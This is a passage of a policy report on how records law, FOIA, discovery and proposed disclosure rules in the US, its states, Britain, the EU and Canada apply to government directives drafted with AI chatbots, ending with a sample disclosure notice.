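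The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The challengers filed their response in August, as American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) announced, and six former heads of the National Archives supported them. The administration insists it is preserving the "lion's share" of presidential records, according to Blackburn's *Former US archivists warn that Trump’s effort to ignore records law jeopardizes*. Three judges heard the case on October 16 and pressed the government's lawyer to name any limit on a President's control of his work papers, as Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

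The case may well go to a higher court. In NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in the George W. Bush administration, said the Trump administration wants the Supreme Court to decide while its lawyers are the ones arguing the case. He also has some doubts that the groups suing have standing, and thinks Congress could probably write a narrower law that would survive. If the Supreme Court accepted only part of OLC's argument, it could strike down the rules on access and leave the duty to preserve records in place.

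### What the dispute means for an AI-drafted executive order

An executive order that starts in an agency leaves copies outside the White House. If the Energy Department drafts an order on pipeline permits, its letter to OMB, the attached draft and the comments other agencies send back are all federal records, which OLC's opinion doesn't affect. An order that White House aides write among themselves may leave only presidential records. If the government wins its appeal, Trump could have those records destroyed without telling anyone.

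Work that a future President's team does before the inauguration usually falls under neither act, because the team isn't yet part of the government. Stephen Miller's group worked out many of the 2025 actions in that period. If aides later use a draft in the White House, it becomes a presidential record, but the prompts behind it may stay in someone's private account and never reach an official file.

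Private chatbot accounts remain a problem after the inauguration. Since 2014, both records acts have required officials who send work messages from a private account to copy or forward them to an official one within 20 days. Congress defined these messages as communications between individuals, so the rule probably doesn't cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. A White House aide's prompts on a personal phone would still be presidential records, and the general duty to preserve records would apply, but no specific rule would get them into the archive.

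### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Under FOIA, anyone can request an agency's records without giving a reason. The act covers OMB and the departments, but not the President or the aides whose only job is to advise him. The Supreme Court explained this exclusion in a 1980 case over reporters' requests for notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls.

The Supreme Court held in 1989 that FOIA covers material only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The test doesn't depend on whether the agency had to preserve the material, so the chat log in the pipeline example might be open to a request while it exists, even if NARA's guidance doesn't make it a federal record. The agency would probably reply that a log the lawyer keeps for her own reference is personal, but that would be harder to argue about the agency's central log.

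An agency doesn't have to recreate records it has deleted, so a reporter who wants the prompts behind an order has to request them quickly. That is difficult if the reporter doesn't yet suspect that AI was involved.

If the prompts still exist, the agency will probably cite Exemption 5, which protects internal documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in court. The exemption includes the deliberative process privilege, which covers documents that predate a decision and were part of the discussion that led to it. The privilege is meant to let officials give frank advice and change their minds without having to defend every abandoned idea in public. It usually doesn't protect facts that the agency can separate from opinions, and it expires after 25 years. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees that releasing it would cause the kind of harm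 the exemption is meant to prevent.

The exemption is strong for drafts. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Sierra Club had requested draft opinions in which federal wildlife staff concluded that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would endanger protected species. The agencies never issued the drafts, and the proposal changed. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the drafts were exempt, even though they contained the staff's final views on that version of the proposal.

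An older D.C. Circuit decision, *Dudman Communications v. Department of the Air Force* (1987), is closer to the AI problem. A company wanted the draft of an official Air Force history to compare with the published book. The court let the Air Force withhold the draft because the comparison would reveal which changes the editors had made. Someone who wants to know how much of a model's text an official rewrote needs the same kind of comparison.

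A requester can argue that the deliberative process privilege protects frank discussion among officials, and that the possibility of disclosure doesn't change what a model writes. Releasing a generic first output would therefore seem to do little harm. A prompt can reveal what an official thinks, as when a lawyer asks for "the strongest argument that this deadline is unnecessary." An agency might reasonably withhold the prompt and release the output, though the output often shows what the prompt asked. No court appears to have decided how the exemption for privileged records applies to either.

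The deliberative process privilege doesn't cover an agency's working law, meaning the standards it applies to people. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court ordered the National Labor Relations Board to release memos explaining why it would not pursue certain complaints, because those memos settled the cases. If an agency's prompt tells a model to reject permit applications that lack a certain document, the prompt works like a rule, and a requester would have a good claim to it. That reasoning doesn't extend to a one-time prompt asking for a draft preamble, which sets no rule.

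Democracy Forward's success in obtaining SweetREX records suggests that material shared within an agency is easiest to get. DOGE had circulated slides and instructions to housing department staff, so the department had copies in its files, whereas a lawyer who prompts a chatbot alone leaves far fewer records.

### The administrative record and discovery

People who sue over a regulation get access to the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. The record includes the proposal, the public comments, and the studies and data the agency considered. Courts normally review a rule only on that record.

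The administrative record usually leaves out internal drafts. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents are not part of the record, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out. As in the *Chenery* and *Morgan* cases, the rationale is that a court judges the reasons an agency published, not how officials arrived at them. An agency can therefore compile a complete record for an AI-drafted rule without including any prompts.

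If a model sorts 100,000 comments and the agency writes in its preamble that 80 percent supported the deadline, the agency has relied on the model's count as evidence. Under *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the 1981 case on a computer model of the power industry, it should disclose the method, which for an LLM includes the prompt. Using a model to draft the paragraph announcing the result would not trigger the same duty. Agencies that use one chat system for both tasks may find it hard to separate the evidence from the drafting.

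Some statutes require a little more disclosure. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must put many of the draft rules it sends to the Office of Management and Budget into the public docket, along with other agencies' written comments and its own replies. Readers can see what changed during White House review, but they can't see earlier drafts, including any written by an AI model.

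Discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, reaches further. Courts rarely allow it in an ordinary APA challenge without strong evidence of bad faith, but they allow it more readily when the claim is constitutional or the dispute is about who made the decision. The humanities grantees learned about the use of ChatGPT through discovery of this kind. Exemption 5 doesn't apply in discovery, and a judge can override the deliberative privilege if they think the need is great enough. A FOIA requester can't overcome the privilege by showing need.

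Discovery can't recover material that nobody kept, though, and a party's duty to preserve evidence starts only when it should expect a lawsuit. The duty covers relevant material even if NARA would classify it as non-record material. An agency about to cancel a thousand grants should expect to be sued, so letting staff delete their chat histories beforehand would be unwise.

### Chatbot logs in Washington State and Britain

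Some governments have already released officials' conversations with chatbots. In 2025, public radio and television reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham under the state's public records law. The logs showed that city staff had used ChatGPT for emails to residents, speeches and policy documents. ChatGPT had also written most of a letter, signed by Bellingham's mayor, supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. Without the log, readers could only have guessed from the letter's style that ChatGPT was involved.

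Washington State's law is more favorable to requesters than the federal one. It defines a public record as any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepared, owned, used or retained, so a requester doesn't have to show that anyone circulated it. The law exempts preliminary drafts and recommendations, but the state supreme court has held that the exemption ends once the agency puts the policy into effect. The court also ruled in 2015 that work messages on an official's personal phone can be public records. If the lawyer in the pipeline example still had her three prompts, they would probably be open to the public in Washington State after the order was signed.

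In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to get part of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The government refused a request for the full history because it mixed personal and official use, but released what Kyle had asked in his official role. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what words such as "quantum" meant.

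Britain's act exempts information about the formulation of government policy, but officials must weigh the exemption against the public interest in disclosure. A central government department can also refuse a request if finding the material would take more than about 24 hours of work. A request for every prompt behind a regulation would be more likely to exceed that limit than the Kyle request, which covered one person's history over a limited period.

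These releases may lead officials to switch to private accounts or stop asking honest questions. Ridiculing a minister for looking up a word, for example, could discourage other ministers from doing the same. The Bellingham letter is a better argument for disclosure, because the public learned from the log about a document the city had sent out under its mayor's name.

### Legal responsibility without proof of authorship

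Suppose an operator sues over the pipeline order a year after the agency head signed it. The agency head is responsible for the order no matter who wrote it, and the operator can argue from the published text alone that the agency never justified the 30-day period.

The operator, however, has to prove that no official chose the deadline. The agency could lawfully have deleted the prompts, the model's draft and the central log before the suit. The surviving emails show that an engineer read a version that already contained the paragraph and didn't object, which looks like human review. The lawyer might remember using the model, but she never noticed the 30-day deadline, so she couldn't say where it came from.

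In the humanities case, the proof existed because Justin Fox happened to paste ChatGPT's answers into lists he sent to other people, which put them in a federal agency's files. If he had read the answers on screen and just typed "yes" or "no" in his own column, the grantees could have shown that DOGE ended their grants, but probably not that a chatbot had supplied the reasons.

A careful agency has its own reasons to keep the drafting history. If the pipeline lawyer's log showed that the model suggested 90 days and that she changed it to 30 after reading the engineers' memo, the log would be the best available evidence that a person made the choice. An agency whose staff approve whatever the model writes would be better off without a log, and the guidance lets both agencies decide whether to keep one.

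## Proposals to disclose AI involvement

An agency that deletes its drafting history could still state in a directive that AI helped write it. No federal law requires this disclosure. Congress does require agencies to publish an annual inventory of how they use AI, and several groups want agencies to disclose AI use in individual directives.

### The annual inventory

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact, Government Executive reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these. Only about half of the 3,611 uses (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

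Some of the growth in disclosed AI uses since 2024 comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because the agency began to include research projects. The article puts the overall rise at nearly 70 percent, while Government Executive's figures show a doubling.

Each entry in an agency's AI inventory describes a tool and its purpose. OMB's form has fields for the problem the AI is supposed to solve, what it produces, who sold it and how far along it is, but none for the specific documents it helped produce. Drafting usually falls under the everyday uses that an agency reports only once. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) links to a separate spreadsheet of these uses. That spreadsheet could look the same whether a model wrote every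 preamble the agency published next year or one employee used a model for one memo.

A few agencies do list tools for writing or cutting regulations. Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury Department reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, though the department's AI strategy had mentioned no such tool. Part of the Department of Health and Human Services reported tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the President's orders on diversity, which is close to what DOGE did at the humanities endowment. A grantee can learn from that entry that the tools exist, but not whether anyone used them on her grant.

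Agencies have to report more about high-impact uses of AI, including whether they tested the AI, whether they completed an impact assessment, and whether people can appeal. But agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that for many of these uses, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover a model that drafts a termination letter.

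The assessments themselves usually stay inside the agency. In September 2026 two groups appealed the EPA's refusal to release its assessments, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (PEER, one of the two, represents public employees in environmental agencies.)

Enforcement is weak as well. Congress passed the requirement in 2022, but the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first AI inventory until March 2026. FedScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticized the delay. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories.

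Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* calls for better AI inventories. One simple improvement would be to link the inventories to rules. OMB already requires an ID for each separately reported use, so an agency that drafted a rule with a listed tool could cite the ID in the rule's preamble. However, OMB currently lets agencies remove the ID column from the public version of the inventory.

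### Questions in public comments

In July 2025 Ascher suggested in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that people commenting on a proposed rule ask the agency whether it used AI. This requires no new law, because anyone can comment. His organization, Governing for Impact, had just tried this with an Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposal to make it easier to fire civil servants in policy jobs.

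It asked eleven questions. The first ten covered whether and how OPM had used AI, which product the agency chose, how it bought the product, whether anyone had fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular task), the training data, the prompts, the outputs, what staff did with the outputs, how they checked them, and how they protected private data. The last was whether people outside the agency had supplied, changed or used the AI. At the humanities endowment, an honest answer to the last question would have revealed DOGE's part in the terminations.

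Ascher argues that the cases requiring agencies to disclose the data and computer models behind a proposal also cover LLMs. Those cases apply fairly well to an LLM that analyzed evidence for a rule. Ascher concedes that they may not cover every use, and they almost certainly don't cover an LLM that only polished the prose. His fallback is that agencies must give a reasoned response to comments that make a serious legal or policy argument. If a comment made such an argument for disclosure, even an agency with no duty to disclose would have to explain why it won't.

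The fallback is the better argument because it doesn't depend on the 1970s case law that Adam Crews thinks today's judges might overrule, but it wouldn't achieve much. OPM could satisfy it with a paragraph saying that its staff had considered every comment and that its choice of software has no bearing on the merits. If OPM ignored the question, someone would have to sue over the whole rule, and under the APA courts must disregard harmless errors.

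OPM published its final rule in February 2026, after receiving 40,500 comments. In her memo for Public Citizen that May, Skerry relies on Ascher's post several times but doesn't mention any answer to the eleven questions. The closest thing to a known reply is still the hint in the Department of Veterans Affairs rule.

Timing is another weakness. The comment period closes before the agency writes its final rule and its responses to comments, which take the most drafting. Ascher's wording allows for this by asking what the agency intends to do, but plans can change. The method also doesn't work for guidance, letters or executive orders, which usually have no comment period. Still, asking takes very little effort, and an evasive answer would be useful to someone who later challenges the rule.

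### Bills and recommendations

Skerry's memo for Public Citizen contains the broadest American proposal. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking and offers these recommendations to limit the harm. Agencies would explain in plain language when they used AI in a rulemaking, which system they used, how they used it, and how it affected the outcome. Any document that AI produced "in whole or in part" would carry a clear disclosure. Agencies would also name a person to contact about technical errors and publish reports comparing AI systems with people doing the same work. The memo proposes no penalty for agencies that fail to disclose, presumably because Congress would have to create one.

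At the panel Newhouse covered, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worried about officials using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company that critics have accused of repeating his opinions. People could weigh that risk only if they knew which model an agency had used.

Congress has done little to require disclosure. The one bill that Skerry discusses, H.R. 67, would encourage agencies to use AI to review existing regulations and sort mass comments. An earlier bill, the Transparent Automated Governance Act of 2023, would have required agencies to notify people when they were dealing with an automated system or when one helped decide their cases, and to let them appeal to a human. A Senate committee approved it, but it never became law. The bill concerned decisions about individuals, so it would have covered a termination letter more easily than a regulation.

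In a 2020 statement, the Administrative Conference advised agencies that transparency about AI could make their systems more legitimate and easier to review. In 2023 it made recommendations on software that searches for outdated or redundant rules. If the results influence a new rulemaking, it said, the agency should disclose the tool and explain how it contributed to the decision. SweetREX, which DOGE built two years later, fits that description almost exactly. However, the conference is only advisory, so the housing department did not have to follow its recommendations.

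Caputo's dossier would disclose more about the system than any of these proposals. He argues that an agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of directives. But readers would learn only how often the agency's model miscounts comments, not whether the model had chosen the valve deadline.

### Contract terms

Goodwin and Salem, writing on Notice & Comment, trace part of the secrecy to how the government buys AI. Agencies mostly buy models under Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, which covers commercial products. Congress created this route in the 1990s to speed up purchasing, and it treats the government essentially as one more customer. The government can ask for more than other customers get, but the seller can refuse. Agencies therefore have little power to demand a model's training data, its weights (the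 numbers that determine its behavior) or its audit logs.

Three attempts to set terms for companies that supply AI to the government have had limited effect. In a memorandum, the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to seek documentation for some uses of AI. The Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum focused on privacy, government data and buying American. Neither memorandum binds a company until an agency puts its terms in a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly, and technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property.

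Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead whenever AI will support decisions that the APA governs. Part 15 is slower, but the two sides negotiate terms, so an agency could make disclosure a condition of the sale. The big advantage over the other proposals is that a contract is enforceable.

But the information would go to the agency, and the public would see it only if the agency released it or a court ordered it to. Some of it also wouldn't help much. Goodwin and Salem worry that a model may have absorbed improper considerations, such as racial stereotypes, from its training data. The worry is fair, but the data runs to trillions of words, and a judge who knew all its sources still couldn't tell whether a stereotype had affected one paragraph of a preamble. Audit logs are far more useful because they record staff's prompts and the model's responses. An agency could require the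 seller to keep them for six years, the usual time limit for suing over a federal rule. In the pipeline example, the prompts and the first draft would then survive even if the lawyer deleted her own copies. Many commercial products already let customers keep such logs, so this term might not need Part 15.

### State rules

States have gone further than Congress, most of all with police reports. Some police departments use software that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires such a report to state that AI wrote it in full or in part and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. Utah passed a simpler law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and a certification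 of accuracy.

California's law on AI-drafted police reports addresses most of the gaps that federal rules leave for directives, including the loss of the first draft. It also provides that the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement, so a defense lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said. Police reports are an easier case than regulations because officers write about events they witnessed and can vouch for. No agency head can vouch for everything in a sixty-page preamble, but she could vouch for a list of the regulation's requirements.

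Other states have rules about official communications more generally. Since 2025, California agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits have had to tell them so and explain how to reach a human. A much broader Kentucky law from the same year requires state bodies to post a clear disclaimer when they use AI to decide something about a citizen or business, to produce material that informs a decision, or to produce information the public can read. Read literally, that would cover nearly every document issued by an office that uses a chatbot.

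### Europe, Britain and Canada

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty covers public authorities and has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments have delayed other parts of the act but not Article 50(4). The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

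The exception would cover most directives. An agency that has a lawyer read a model's draft and then issues it under an official's name meets both conditions and can publish it without a label. Lawmakers presumably reasoned that readers don't need a warning if somebody answers for the text. American law treats a signature the same way. But the act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so DOGE's half hour per rule might qualify. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code on labeling, from December 2025, would have asked publishers who use the exception to record who was responsible for the text and when they approved it. That record would help investigators but not readers. The exception aside, a binding regulation may not count as text published "to inform" people, since its purpose is to command them.

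Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard works more like the American inventory. Public bodies fill in a record for each tool, explaining what it does, how it fits into a decision and how people oversee it, and the government publishes the records online. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for its central departments. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly, so an ordinary chat system for drafting probably falls outside it. Departments were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, though departments have added more since. The standard is government policy rather than statute, and there is no fine for ignoring it.

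Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to Friedler's test. It applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official approve the result. Departments must score the system's likely impact on a questionnaire, publish the score, notify people before the decision and explain the decision afterward. If Canadian officials had used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to end, they should have told the grantees. But the directive covers decisions in individual cases, so a department that had a model draft a general regulation would probably not have to notify anyone. As in Britain, the government disciplines its own departments, and there is no outside penalty.

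| Rule or proposal | What the agency discloses | When | To whom | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventory | Tools and their purposes | Once a year | OMB and the public | Criticism from auditors |
| Questions in comments | Product, prompts, outputs, checks | In the final rule | Commenters and courts | A lawsuit over the rule |
| Public Citizen's memo | AI's part in each document | At publication | Readers | None proposed |
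| Negotiated contracts | Training data, weights, logs | During the contract | The agency | Contract law |
| Administrative Conference | How a tool influenced a new rulemaking | With the rule | Readers | None |
| California police reports | The program, the officer's certification | In each report | Anyone who gets the report | Defense lawyers can raise a breach |
| EU AI Act | That the text is artificial, unless somebody reviewed it | At publication | Readers | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies |
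| British standard | How a tool works and who oversees it | While the tool is in use | The public | Government policy |
| Canadian directive | An impact score, a notice, an explanation | Before and after a decision | The public and the person affected | Internal discipline |

### A label on everything

If agencies had to disclose any use of AI, almost every rule would soon need a disclosure. OMB's list of everyday uses includes AI features in word processors. An OMB official told a conference covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Readers would learn to skip a sentence such as "AI assisted in preparing this document", as Californians skip the cancer warnings that state law requires on many shops and products.

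This is a serious objection to the "in whole or in part" wording and to Kentucky's law, but a narrower trigger would avoid it. Using the five-level scale of AI involvement, agencies could disclose only when a model wrote the first draft of the requirements or the reasons, sorted the evidence, or helped choose the action, and not when it helped with research or editing. Some cases would fall between levels, such as a lawyer asking a model to rewrite one paragraph from scratch, and officials would argue about them as they now argue about "principal basis." But a notice would still tell readers something, because some documents would lack one.

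### Effects on trust

Officials may also fear that people will trust a directive less once they know a model wrote it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this kind of reaction in 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a company 18 percent less if it disclosed using AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using it 20 percent less. Neither the wording of the disclosure nor whether it was compulsory made much difference.

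Research on news suggests that the wording of a disclosure can matter. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. The drop came from readers assuming that AI had done everything, and it disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style. In a study of 1,483 people, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that a list of sources offset most of the loss of trust in AI-labeled news.

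Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest got no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the message was, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

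The results differ partly because the experiments asked different questions. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person or company that had used AI, while the other experiments were mostly about the text. A directive involves both, but none of the experiments used a regulation or a letter from an agency, so the size of the effect in government is unknown. Rules also differ from headlines in that people have to obey them whether or not they trust them.

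Even a large drop in trust would be a poor reason for secrecy. If people trust a rule less because nobody at the agency thought about it, their distrust is justified, and hiding the fact only delays it. The more practical problem is that officials have an incentive not to disclose. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when a third party exposes AI use than when the user admits it. But even if exposure reduced trust twice as much as admission, an official who cares only about trust would do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and for most directives it is far below that. Voluntary disclosure will therefore be rare, and will probably come mostly from agencies that have little to hide.

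### Candor and detection

Agencies could object that disclosure would discourage frank discussion, which is also why they withhold drafts. That objection would be reasonable if they had to disclose everything on Governing for Impact's list. A lawyer who expects the public to read every prompt won't ask a model for the weakest point in the agency's case, even though that is one of the more useful things to ask.

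The objection is much weaker against disclosing that a model wrote the first draft, because that reveals nobody's opinion. Some prompts also deserve no protection. At the panel Newhouse covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights imagined officials telling a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. Such an instruction determines which evidence the agency will see and isn't advice to a superior, so the agency should have to publish it along with the result.

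Disclosure requirements are hard to enforce. AI-detection software is little help with legal text, so a reader who suspects an agency left out a required notice usually can't prove it.

Many disclosure rules work without a detector, however. Nobody can tell from a company's financial report whether the chief executive who certified it had reviewed it, but a knowingly false certification is a crime. Enforcing AI notices would likewise depend on witnesses, leaks and logs. An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could compare the notices on fifty directives a year with the chat logs. That would work only if the agency kept the logs, and the National Archives now leaves that decision largely to the agency.

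### A sample notice

A useful notice could be short. For the emergency order on corroded pipes, it might look like this:

> A lawyer in this agency used [product and version] to write the first draft of sections 2 to 5 from an engineering memo dated March 3. Staff rewrote sections 2 and 3. No AI system chose the pipelines covered, the requirements or the deadlines. On March 9, J. Ortiz, senior pipeline engineer, compared every requirement and deadline in section 4 with the memo. Administrator L. Chen, the responsible official, decided to issue this order and read section 4 before signing it. The prompts and the first draft are in the agency's file on this order.

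Most of the benefit would come from having to write the notice. In the original example, neither the lawyer nor the engineer noticed the valve deadline that the model had added. To complete the second entry honestly, Ortiz would have to check each requirement against the memo, and would find that the memo didn't include the valve deadline. If the agency published the notice without doing that work, the last sentence of the first entry would be false. Pipeline operators could then challenge that specific statement, whereas now they would have to prove that nobody had thought about the valves.

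The third entry is meant to keep blame from shifting to subordinates. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An engineer whose name appears alone beneath an AI-drafted order would be an obvious candidate. The administrator should therefore have to state what she decided and what she read, even if she read only one section.

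For regulations, the committee that governs the form of Federal Register documents could require such a notice. An executive order has no preamble, so the notice would most naturally go in the letter sent to OMB with the draft, which a President would have to choose to release. Individual letters would need only a sentence or two. At the humanities endowment, an accurate notice would have told grantees that two DOGE employees had asked ChatGPT whether each project related to DEI, that nobody had checked the answers, and that the chairman whose name was on the letter had been overruled. Officials would probably not have sent that letter. A requirement to write it might have stopped the terminations, or might just as easily have produced a false notice.
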